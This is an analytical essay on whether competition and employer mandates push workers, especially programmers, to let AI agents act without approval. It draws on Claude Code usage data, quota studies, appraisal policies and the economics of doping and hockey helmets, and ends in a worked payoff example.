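# Competitive pressure on workers to hand authority to AI agents

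## What it means to hand authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as giving answers. Programmers were the first workers to use agents on a large scale, and a programmer who uses one must decide how closely to supervise it. Suppose the job is to move a company's billing software to a newer version of a code library. The programmer can review and approve every file change and command before the agent carries it out, or let the agent run unattended and check the result at the end. Letting it run unattended frees the programmer to do other work, but it also means the agent makes many small decisions that the programmer never sees.

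Some workers would rather keep approving an agent's actions, but may face competitive pressure to stop once their colleagues have. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage people face from not using AI when others do, even if no one requires them to use it. A mandate is an employer's explicit requirement to use AI, backed by a penalty or reward. Either can push a worker to give up approvals and let the agent run unattended.

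### Answers, approvals and authority

Handing authority to an AI agent means letting it decide and act within some range without a person approving each action. The range can be narrow, such as editing files in one folder and running the tests, or as wide as everything a programmer's own account can access. Not all uses of AI involve handing over authority. A programmer who pastes an error message into a chatbot, reads the reply and types in the fix has used AI only for an answer. An agent under step-by-step approval does act, but it takes each action only after a person approves it.

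Adoption statistics usually don't distinguish between using an agent and handing it authority. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. A developer who checks every command counts the same as one who checks none, so the figure could double without anyone handing over more authority.

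The word "agent" has no standard definition, so it doesn't help much in determining how much authority a worker has handed over. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions include some handover of authority. For their own measurements, Anthropic's researchers used a broader definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which doesn't specify how much authority the worker has handed over.

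A programmer who approves every command also has limited control, because the agent has usually chosen the command and the programmer can only veto it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each instruction led to around ten actions. The percentages are rough because they depend on the model's reading of the transcripts.

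### A scale of autonomy levels

An autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must approve, check or take over. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars, and for AI agents it adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user. To show the differences they follow one piece of office work through all five, a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

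- **Level 1, operator.** The worker plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a document when asked.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the worker edits it, and they divide the tasks. The worker might keep the data analysis, and can take over any part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads. It asks the worker which literature deserves a closer look, and the worker can comment and request changes but does not edit the output directly.
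- **Level 4, approver.** The agent plans and works alone, and returns only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance at a login screen or before settling the report's format.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent delivers the finished report. The worker can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Coding fits the same scale, but loosely. Software that completes a line of code as the programmer types belongs at the operator level. The programmer who confirms every command also sits near the bottom of the scale, because Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having little autonomy, however capable it is. Despite the name, this programmer is not an "approver", since at that level the agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions. The unattended run belongs somewhere between approver and observer, since the agent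 need not ask for anything but the programmer can still interrupt and redirect it. Developers seem to find the fit loose too. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a pilot survey, participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, and the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale running from close supervision to independent work.

In the office example, the model, the tools and the request are the same at every level. This illustrates the main claim of Feng and colleagues, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They have in mind the companies that build agents, but the point also applies to workers. A better model makes a higher level more attractive, but someone still has to choose that level, whether that is the vendor, the employer or the worker.

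### How much authority users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best early measurements of how much authority users give agents, which the adoption surveys don't measure. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn is the work the agent does between the user's messages).

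Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who are no longer asked about every action can't stop the agent by saying no, so they have more need to interrupt it. The experienced users may also have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, because they were unusually heavy users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day.

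Most of this unattended work was short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw from outside customers' own systems, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The figures are therefore little evidence of how far office workers in general hand over authority.

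By the summer, manual approval in Claude Code had become close to a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

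Most of the commands behind the 97% approval rate are routine, and a careful reader would approve most of them too. The figure also leaves out users who had switched the prompts off. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users who turn down two plans in five still care what the agent does. This matches the division found in the transcripts, where people kept the planning for themselves and left the execution to the agent.

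Surveys cover some of what usage logs miss. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy reviewed actions less closely and did not compensate with more safeguards. The respondents were volunteers who already used agents. They reported their own habits, which people tend to describe too favorably, so the true share is, if anything, higher.

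### The change of default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked new users to approve each step by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced an alternative in March, describes this default as deliberately conservative, with approval required for every file write and command. In auto mode, a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action in the user's place. It allows actions it judges safe and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

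On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, partly because the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in tests. Auto mode remained opt-in for large organisations on the Enterprise plan. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic extended the new default to most of its other apps and promised to notify Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them.

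Individual users can reverse the change with a keystroke or a menu, and those who had already set a default kept it. Administrators can set a default for a whole organisation or disable auto mode. The announcement describes no way for them to take manual approval away from users. Employers can still encourage auto mode by making it the default, as Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic presents, did for all 550 of its employees.

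A session in auto mode counts as handed-over authority in the sense used here, because a classifier, not the worker, checks the agent's actions. Users in the February figures had to take extra steps to run an agent without approvals, but since August, users on the affected plans have had to take extra steps to get approvals. Any rise in unattended work after August will therefore be hard to interpret as a change in what workers want.

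### Why autonomy rises

Competition is one possible reason for these trends, and there are at least three others.

Anthropic favours trust as the explanation. Automatic approval rose gradually as users gained experience, and the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one. This looks more like people getting used to a tool than responding to sudden gains in its ability. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes agents that adjust how often they ask, likewise starts from the observation that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while.

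Workers also hand over authority for convenience or out of fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, notes that once sessions last for hours or several run side by side, the person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a long run of approvals as a preference, since it may only reflect habit or a deadline.

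Product design has a less visible influence on how much authority people give agents. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in eleven activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities about 2%. On average, developers supervised security work only slightly more tightly than documentation. The researchers suggest that this is due to habit and because many products set permissions for a whole session or project rather than for each kind of work.

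But the direct evidence for competition is thin. In the same survey, developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The correlation was 0.21, so one answer accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. It also concerns accepting finished code, not letting an agent act without approval. And being overloaded could cause people both to skim the code and to feel behind. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing the agent wrote. That is pressure, but a client or manager can set a deadline without any competition being involved.

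Anthropic, which sells AI agents, reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes that programmers send to colleagues for review). This gives some idea of the competition a worker who still approves each action might face. Anthropic does not say whether those users were already faster. Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, the figure would show only that workers have a reason to switch, and we still wouldn't know how many switched for that reason. To isolate the effect of competition, a study would have to follow the same workers, on the same product with the same default, before and after their colleagues stopped approving each action. None of the studies above does this, so they document well that workers are handing over more authority but don't establish why.

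### When an option stops being optional

The programmer from the beginning can always turn the approvals back on with one keystroke, so leaving them off is formally optional. But that option is of little use if turning them on means finishing visibly less than everyone else on the team, and the people who finish least lose their contracts. As a provisional definition, handing over authority is effectively compulsory when it is formally optional but refusing leaves the worker without an acceptable alternative. Applying this definition depends largely on what counts as "acceptable", which needs a standard of its own. Having to leave the trade would probably meet the definition, but a somewhat smaller bonus probably would not.

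The problem is older than AI, and sport and medicine are natural places to look for arguments about it. Doping is the use of drugs or methods that a sport forbids in order to perform better. A cyclist who does not want to dope, and whose coach does not demand it, may still have to race against riders who have raised the pace by doping. Cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or devices by healthy people to improve attention, memory or wakefulness, raises the same worry about work. If a stimulant lets one junior lawyer work until two in the morning, the firm may come to expect the same of a colleague who would rather sleep. In both cases nobody has given an order, but each person who adopts the practice makes it harder for the next to abstain.

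Neither comparison fits exactly. A race has one winner, so most of a rider's gain from doping is positional, meaning that it comes from doing better than others and disappears when everyone improves equally. Shipping software sooner can be an absolute gain, because customers can benefit even if every rival ships just as fast. Doping also puts the rider's body at risk, whereas the programmer gives up a say in how the work gets done.

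## Employer mandates and competition from colleagues and rival firms

A programmer moving billing software to a newer library might run an AI agent unattended without wanting to. The employer could order it and give a bad appraisal to anyone who refuses. Even without an order, colleagues who leave their agents unattended might finish two such jobs a week, until the manager expects that pace from everyone. The pressure might also come from outside the company. A rival that no longer pays people to read every command its agents run can do the same work for less, and the programmer's employer has to cut its own costs or lose the client.

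These routes often overlap, and one way to tell them apart is to imagine removing one cause at a time. If the programmer could go back to approving each step without penalty once the employer withdrew the order, the mandate was responsible. If going back would still mean the lowest output on the team, the pressure comes from colleagues. If the manager would accept slower work but can't afford it at the price clients now pay, the pressure comes from rival firms. Only the last two are competitive pressure, because a mandate would bind the programmer even if nobody else used AI.

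### A usage quota at a medical-device company

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on how workers respond to a mandate. The researchers, at the University of Hong Kong, obtained the text and time of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company typed into its internal AI assistant between March and December 2025. The assistant was a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek's language models and could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes.

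In the first month only 14.8% of employees sent it even one query. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose sharply, to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June, but after three months under the mandate about two in five had still never used it. Either many of them accepted the penalty or the company didn't enforce it strictly. So even an explicit mandate may leave workers some choice, depending on what happens to those who refuse.

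Employees who complied mostly did no more than they had to. Among those who used the assistant at all in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Economists call this clustering at a threshold "bunching" and take it as a sign that people are responding to the rule, since ordinary work would rarely require exactly 200 queries. Queries also clustered at the end of the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few workdays for 7–8%.

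The researchers also had a language model classify the content of the queries, and checked 1,000 of its classifications against those of human readers. They found that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The true share was probably higher, because a query counted as a repeat only if it exactly copied one the same employee had made earlier that month.

In July headquarters cut the target to 100, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Nineteen adopted the new target at once, eight more did so over the following months, and fifteen enforced the old one until the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches that had not, month by month, allowing for lasting differences between individuals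 and for changes that affected the whole company.

The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries made up 26 of those 29. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Sales employees, the only staff whose individual output the researchers could observe, sold 7% more per month.

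The sales result is somewhat less secure than the others because it comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, although it held up when the researchers left out each branch in turn. They can't say whether sales rose because staff wasted less time on filler, used the assistant better or avoided a rush at the end of the month. The study also compared a strict quota with a milder one, so it doesn't show what would happen without any quota. And because the original mandate began everywhere on the same day, the researchers can't tell how much of the growth in first-time use it caused.

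This case shows little sign of competitive pressure. Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in the first month, and more would presumably have done so if they had needed it to keep up with one another. The quota did not make anyone hand over authority either. It applied to a chatbot that gave answers, and an employee could meet it by asking 200 questions, even if they ignored every reply.

Workers may keep using an AI tool after their employer stops requiring it. CUHK Business School describes a study at a large online education company in China, where sales staff had to use an AI tool that helped them suggest teachers for trial classes. The requirement was temporary and meant only to ensure a fair test, but staff kept using the tool afterwards, which surprised the researchers. A worker who started under orders may therefore look like a willing user a few months later, which makes it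 harder to tell from usage figures whether workers had a choice.

### AI use in appraisals and promotions

Other employers have written AI use into appraisals, where the penalty comes later than a fine but may be much larger. In 2026, Meta made AI use a formal part of its performance reviews, with consequences for promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, by 龙 for a Chinese financial news site, reported that the measures Meta tracked included engineers' counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies meter AI use. Some employees concluded that a high count would earn them a good rating and deliberately ran up their token use, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

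Chinese employers have set similar targets, many of which appear in *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). One internet company in Shenzhen requires programmers in one department to have AI generate more than 80% of their code. It checks the share every quarter, and programmers who fall short may get worse appraisals. Its software sometimes mistakes AI-written code for human work, so programmers post screenshots in a group chat to insist that they did not write it. Alibaba's e-commerce business includes the adoption of AI tools in employees' objectives, and the delivery company Meituan counts growth due to AI in its appraisals. The head of Xiaomi's language-model team said publicly that members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign.

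The same article mentions a February *Financial Times* report that the consulting firm Accenture had linked AI use to eligibility for promotion. A senior consultant there could presumably refuse to use AI and keep the job, but would stay at the same rank. Whether that is an acceptable alternative depends on the standard one applies, and the case is harder to judge than a fine of 2% of a month's pay.

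Several employers have since pulled back from evaluating workers on their AI use. In April 2026, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the language-learning company had stopped doing so, nearly a year after announcing the policy (Munis 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). In September, Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or dashboards of AI adoption.

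How much Meta has changed is in dispute. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, reports Meta's position that it always judged people by their contributions and never used the label "AI Native" in appraisals. Some employees disagree, and about two dozen sued in July over Meta's May layoffs, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026). They argue that the usage measures penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not add to their usage counts. Meta denies this.

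By November 2026 the *Washington Post* had explained why such mandates can backfire. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reproduces part of the article, in which the Stanford management researcher Arvind Karunakaran warns that people can consume many tokens without creating much value. Research that Karunakaran co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply superficially. The queries at the medical-device company fit this last finding well.

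Some managers have restricted AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written messages from internal communication because staff sent her so many.

At Meta, though, withdrawing the measure did not necessarily make AI optional. The September memo tells managers to consider output quality, speed and the difficulty of the problems. It also reports that engineers now make 93% of code changes with help from AI agents. An engineer who declines to use agents no longer has to worry about a low token count, but still has to match the speed of colleagues who use them. The 93% figure does not show how many of the agents run without approvals.

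### Workloads that assume AI

As a social media coordinator, Noella Williams had to produce around 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged her to write them with ChatGPT but never required it. Williams objected to AI because of its environmental impact, but in *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) she said that using it was the only way to keep up with the workload. She said the posts performed poorly anyway. She lost the job in July 2025.

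This comes close to the definition of effectively compulsory use, since nobody ordered her to use ChatGPT but she could not do the work she was assigned without it. It is less clear that competition was the cause. Her employer chose the number of posts, and Bekele does not report that colleagues had shown that 15 was possible. Managers can set an output target that only AI users can meet, even if nobody has met it yet.

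A designer whom 虎嗅网 calls Zhao Yang drew cartoon characters for a subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. After AI tools had spread through the team and made drawing faster, management doubled the workload. From early 2026 each designer had to produce 18 AI-generated stickers a week and make at least 40% of each month's images with AI. Zhao had to generate 50 or 60 images to get one fit to publish. Her boss walked past the desks every afternoon and criticised designers who didn't have an AI tool open.

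Dropping the 40% rule would have changed little for Zhao. A designer who drew by hand would still have had to produce 18 stickers a week, a quota management had set with AI in mind. Designers had to use the time AI saved to make more stickers. The company laid Zhao off in April, shortly after she had trained an AI assistant to draw her character reliably.

Managers can set bonuses on the assumption that employees will use AI. The cybersecurity company Mimecast includes AI in its appraisals and ties bonuses partly to company-wide results. Its vice president for AI, Tim Seamans, said in an interview for *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) that the targets don't require AI but are "almost unachievable" without it. Employees who don't adopt the right mindset would tend to get lower ratings. AI agents also send Mimecast's managers regular reports on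 how much each employee uses AI, although Seamans says the company doesn't reward the amount of use itself.

Bekele recounts that a leaked 2025 memo from the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, asked teams to show why they couldn't do a job with AI before requesting more resources. A team can still refuse to use AI, but it would have a hard time getting more staff to help with the extra work.

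These standards can rise even when the AI doesn't work. For *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months, beginning in spring 2025. They said that they took on more work and complained less in a weak job market, and that executives expected enthusiasm about AI. Managers often went along with requests to automate work even when they saw little value in it. When an AI tool failed to produce a coherent draft, some wrote a clean one themselves and credited the tool. Some also felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI.

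Enriquez doesn't say how she chose the managers or how many of the 50 had pretended in this way, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this is. The managers describe pressure mainly from executives and the fear of unemployment, but their pretending probably puts pressure on colleagues too. A manager who presents several hours of private work as the output of an AI tool gives executives a reason to expect the same speed from everyone else, and the next manager then has to meet a standard that nobody reached with AI.

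虎嗅网 reports the same phenomenon in China, where some employees had to pass off plans they had written themselves as AI-generated before their superiors would approve them. The article also cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees worldwide, in which 75% of company leaders but only 45% of employees thought their company's adoption of AI over the past year had succeeded. Leaders may know things that employees don't, but false reports of success could also explain the gap.

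Workers can also have good reason to hide that they used AI. Tangermann describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, not how good it was. Their decisions were favourable 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI, compared with 24% when the employee had. In offices where managers think this way, the trust gained by not using AI partly offsets the lost speed. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest in jobs where managers count output, such as posts, stickers or pull requests, and weaker where a career depends on a manager's trust.

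### Pressure from rival firms

The classic account of firms that adopt a technology because their rivals have done so comes from farming. In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described farmers as running on a treadmill. Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4.50 to grow, and a new machine cuts the cost to $3.50. Each farm is too small to affect the price, so the first farmers to buy the machine make $1.50 a bushel instead of 50 cents. Other farmers see their success and buy it too, and total output grows. People don't eat much more bread when it gets cheaper, so the extra wheat pushes the price down sharply, say to $4.

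Farmers with the machine now make 50 cents a bushel again, while those without it lose 50 cents a bushel and have to buy one or eventually sell their land, often to a neighbour who bought the machine early. No one ordered these late adopters to change, and buying the machine leaves them no better off than when they started. They buy it only to avoid a loss caused by other farmers' adoption.

If some freelance programmers quote less because they no longer review every step an AI agent takes, the going rate falls, and a freelancer who still reviews carefully earns less for the same work. In a firm, the employer faces the lower price first and then decides how to respond, perhaps with a mandate, a higher target or fewer staff. An employee may therefore experience pressure from rival firms as pressure from the boss, who may honestly say that there was no alternative.

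But wheat is a special case because buyers can't tell which machine harvested it and wouldn't care. A hospital buying billing software can ask who checked the code, and may be willing to pay for the checking. A firm that keeps human oversight can charge more, or at least stay in business, where customers value that oversight or a regulator insists on it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from using AI to handing it authority. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource allocation. Human oversight would then slow a company down, and they think the work would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee effectively anyway. A company that kept strict oversight would be at a disadvantage against rivals that ceded substantial control, and might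 become uncompetitive. Over time, companies that resist would give way to those that don't, even if everyone involved would have preferred to keep people in charge.

They point to further incentives to hand authority to AI. Investors favour firms that can expand by copying software, which is quicker than training people. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, while few comparable burdens apply to AI. Companies that expect to automate a task also have less reason to train people to do it. This could reinforce the other incentives, since a company that stops training people will eventually have fewer who can check an agent's work.

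The argument depends on oversight costing a company more than the mistakes it prevents, which won't always be true. A company whose agents delete a client's records may lose the client, so a company can lose business through carelessness as well as slowness. Competition is a weak check on carelessness, however, when the damage appears years later or falls on someone other than the customer. Competition might also favour firms that give up step-by-step approval but keep some control, for example by checking one action in fifty or by using a second AI system, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

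*Gradual Disempowerment* offers no measurements of firms that kept or gave up oversight. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters a great deal for the main conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that humanity as a whole could lose its influence. It matters less for the programmer. Even if AI never improved again, the programmer would feel the pressure as soon as unattended agents were cheaper overall for jobs like the billing migration.

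Evidence that competition between firms already works this way is weak. David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that firms which fail to adopt AI "risk falling behind" competitors. His statement, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (Walton, 2026), cites an average improvement of 66% in employees' performance. That figure is the average of three very different results: 13.8% more customer inquiries per hour, 59% more business documents per hour and 126% more programming projects per week. All three measure how fast people complete tasks. A firm's costs also depend on what happens before and after those tasks, and on whether the extra output is worth anything.

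Firms may act because they believe they are falling behind, whether or not they are. A workplace expert quoted in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) compares companies' decisions about deploying AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. 虎嗅网 puts more weight on managers' fear of missing out, and adds that technology companies want their own staff to use AI tools because this helps sell them to customers. An employer with either motive may say that competition leaves it no choice before rivals have taken any of its clients.

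### Rules about autonomy itself

The quotas and appraisal rules above compel workers to use AI, but none specifies how much autonomy workers must give it or penalises them for approving each action. The Shenzhen programmers, for example, can reach 80% AI-written code while confirming every command and reading every line.

DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service, comes closest to an exception. Its founder, Chen Hang, said in a speech in April that staff may not write documents by hand and that he criticises anyone whose document was clearly written by a person. They may not take notes in meetings either, because AI produces the minutes and handles the follow-up. A strict ban on writing would put staff at the consultant level or above on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. They could still reject a draft as often as they liked, so the rule leaves them the final say.

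Measuring employees by token count may unintentionally encourage them to give agents more autonomy. An agent that runs all night uses far more tokens than one that stops every minute to wait for approval, so an employee who wants a high count has a reason to let it run. A query quota doesn't have this effect, because the employee must type each query. It is not known whether any of Meta's engineers stopped requiring approvals to raise their counts.

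Employers' explicit rules about AI autonomy can also limit it. Walton told the committee that many companies require a person to review AI recommendations on hiring, firing, promotion and pay. The clearest case of an employer encouraging autonomy is still Garner Health's choice of auto mode as its default, which is weaker than a requirement.

An employer can push workers to give AI agents more autonomy without requiring it. If a manager set the whole team's target by the output of the programmers who use auto mode, those who still approved every action would have to make up any shortfall by working longer or reviewing less carefully, and many would probably switch the approvals off.

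## The doping argument as a collective action problem at work

If everyone on that team switches the approvals off, output rises by about the same amount for each programmer, so none gains on the others, and the manager gets used to the higher output. If the programmers valued the approvals, they may all be worse off, even though each made a sensible choice. This is a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone likes less than another they could reach together.

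If the programmers face a collective action problem, a rule requiring all of them to approve each step an agent takes would give them something they want but can't get individually. Otherwise, it would only take away a useful tool. Philosophers and economists have examined the same question for doping.

### The argument for banning doping

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, ranked four possible policies as a single athlete would see them, from best to worst:

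1. Only this athlete may dope.
2. Nobody may dope.
3. Everybody may dope.
4. Everybody except this athlete may dope.

The athlete would accept some damage to health for a better chance of winning, which explains the top and bottom of the list. If everybody dopes, though, the athlete suffers the side effects and is no more likely to win, so banning doping for everyone is better than allowing it for everyone. A league can't give every athlete their first choice, so a ban is the best policy it can offer to all of them.

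Chwang turns this ranking into an argument with six steps, which also has a version for workers and AI agents:

| Step | In sport | At work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Doping harms the athletes who do it. | Handing over authority costs workers something they value. |
| 2. Lost advantage | Doping gives no competitive advantage if others dope too. | Handing over authority gives no advantage over colleagues who do the same. |
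| 3. Preference (from 1 and 2) | Athletes prefer a ban for all to permission for all. | Workers would rather all keep their approvals than all give them up. |
| 4. Impartiality | A league should not let some athletes dope and forbid others. | An employer should not let some workers give up approvals and forbid others. |
| 5. Beneficence | Within limits, a league should give athletes what they want. | Within limits, an employer should give workers what they want. |
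| 6. Conclusion | The league should ban doping. | The employer should have everyone keep their approvals. |

The first two steps are factual claims, and the rest of the argument depends on them. The second step fits sport particularly well because athletes and fans care mainly about who wins. But Chwang concedes that a musician who takes a drug for stage fright also gives the audience a better concert.

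The moral steps are weaker at work. Chwang holds that athletic organisations have a primary duty to protect their athletes, limited by other interests such as those of spectators. An employer also answers to owners and customers, and earns more if unattended agents get more done, so it may resist restraint even if every worker wants it. A union would fit the fifth step better, but it usually can't set the rules alone. The fourth step seems reasonable for two people in the same job, though it presumably allows stricter rules for payroll software than for documentation.

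A league also governs all the competitors at once, so Chwang considers doping a trivial problem compared with air pollution, provided the league can enforce its ban. An employer can set rules for its own programmers but not for a rival firm that undercuts it. The argument therefore applies better to competition between colleagues than to competition between firms or freelancers.

Some athletes might respond to a drug better than their rivals do, and they could prefer that everyone be allowed to use it. Chwang replies that hardly any athlete has good reason to expect such an advantage. Workers often do have good reason to expect one from AI agents. A programmer who quickly spots errors in finished code may know from last month's figures that unattended agents help her more than they help a colleague who has to read everything twice.

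Chwang has another reply for cases where everyone knows who would benefit. For each athlete who would win a prize only if doping were allowed, another would win it only under a ban. The prizes cancel out, leaving the damage to health as the deciding reason for a ban. This reasoning applies to promotions if the company has a fixed number of them, but not to jobs or pay rises that exist only because the team produced more.

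### Hockey players without helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same pattern nearly forty years earlier in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He starts with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet but that he didn't, "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't.

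Hockey players who skated without helmets almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). The National Hockey League introduced such a rule in 1979. The ballots are useful evidence because they show what players wanted everyone to do, while their behaviour alone would have suggested that they didn't want helmets.

Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, but they also mentioned vanity and the fear of ridicule. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem timid, but nobody thinks this of a baseball batter whose league requires one. Similarly, a programmer who alone insists on approving every command may seem slow or afraid of AI, and a rule for the whole team would remove that embarrassment. So if workers wanted a common rule, that wouldn't prove that competition was the reason.

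Schelling generalises the case into a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each person has two options and does better by choosing the first, whatever the others do. But each person also does better when more of the others choose the second. If enough people choose the second, they do better than if everyone had chosen the first.

### A worked example

A small calculation makes the conditions for a trap exact. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Each worker on a team either adopts, meaning that they hand over authority to an agent, or abstains. Let

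- *b* be the absolute gain to an adopter, such as less tedious work, which remains when everyone adopts;
- *c* be the cost to the worker of handing over authority;
- *p* be the positional stake, which is what a worker gains by being ahead of all colleagues or loses by being behind them all;
- *x* be the share of the other workers who adopt.

An adopter gets *b* − *c* + *p*(1 − *x*), and an abstainer gets −*px*. The first adopter gains the full stake *p* by getting ahead of everyone else, while the last adopter gains none of it. An abstainer loses nothing while nobody adopts, but loses the full stake once everyone else has adopted.

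Subtracting the payoff for not adopting from the payoff for adopting gives *b* − *c* + *p*, which does not depend on *x*. A worker is therefore better off adopting whenever *b* + *p* is greater than *c*, however many others have adopted. But if everyone adopts, each worker gets *b* − *c*, which is negative when the cost *c* exceeds the absolute gain *b*. The team is trapped when both conditions hold, which means *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *p*.

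With *c* = 5 and *p* = 6, the results for a small and a large absolute gain are:

| What happens | Worker's result if *b* = 2 | Worker's result if *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The worker adopts alone | 3 | 7 |
| Nobody adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone adopts | −3 | 1 |
| The worker abstains alone | −6 | −6 |

When *b* is 2, the outcomes come in the same order as in Chwang's ranking. Every worker adopts, and each would be 3 points better off if nobody had.

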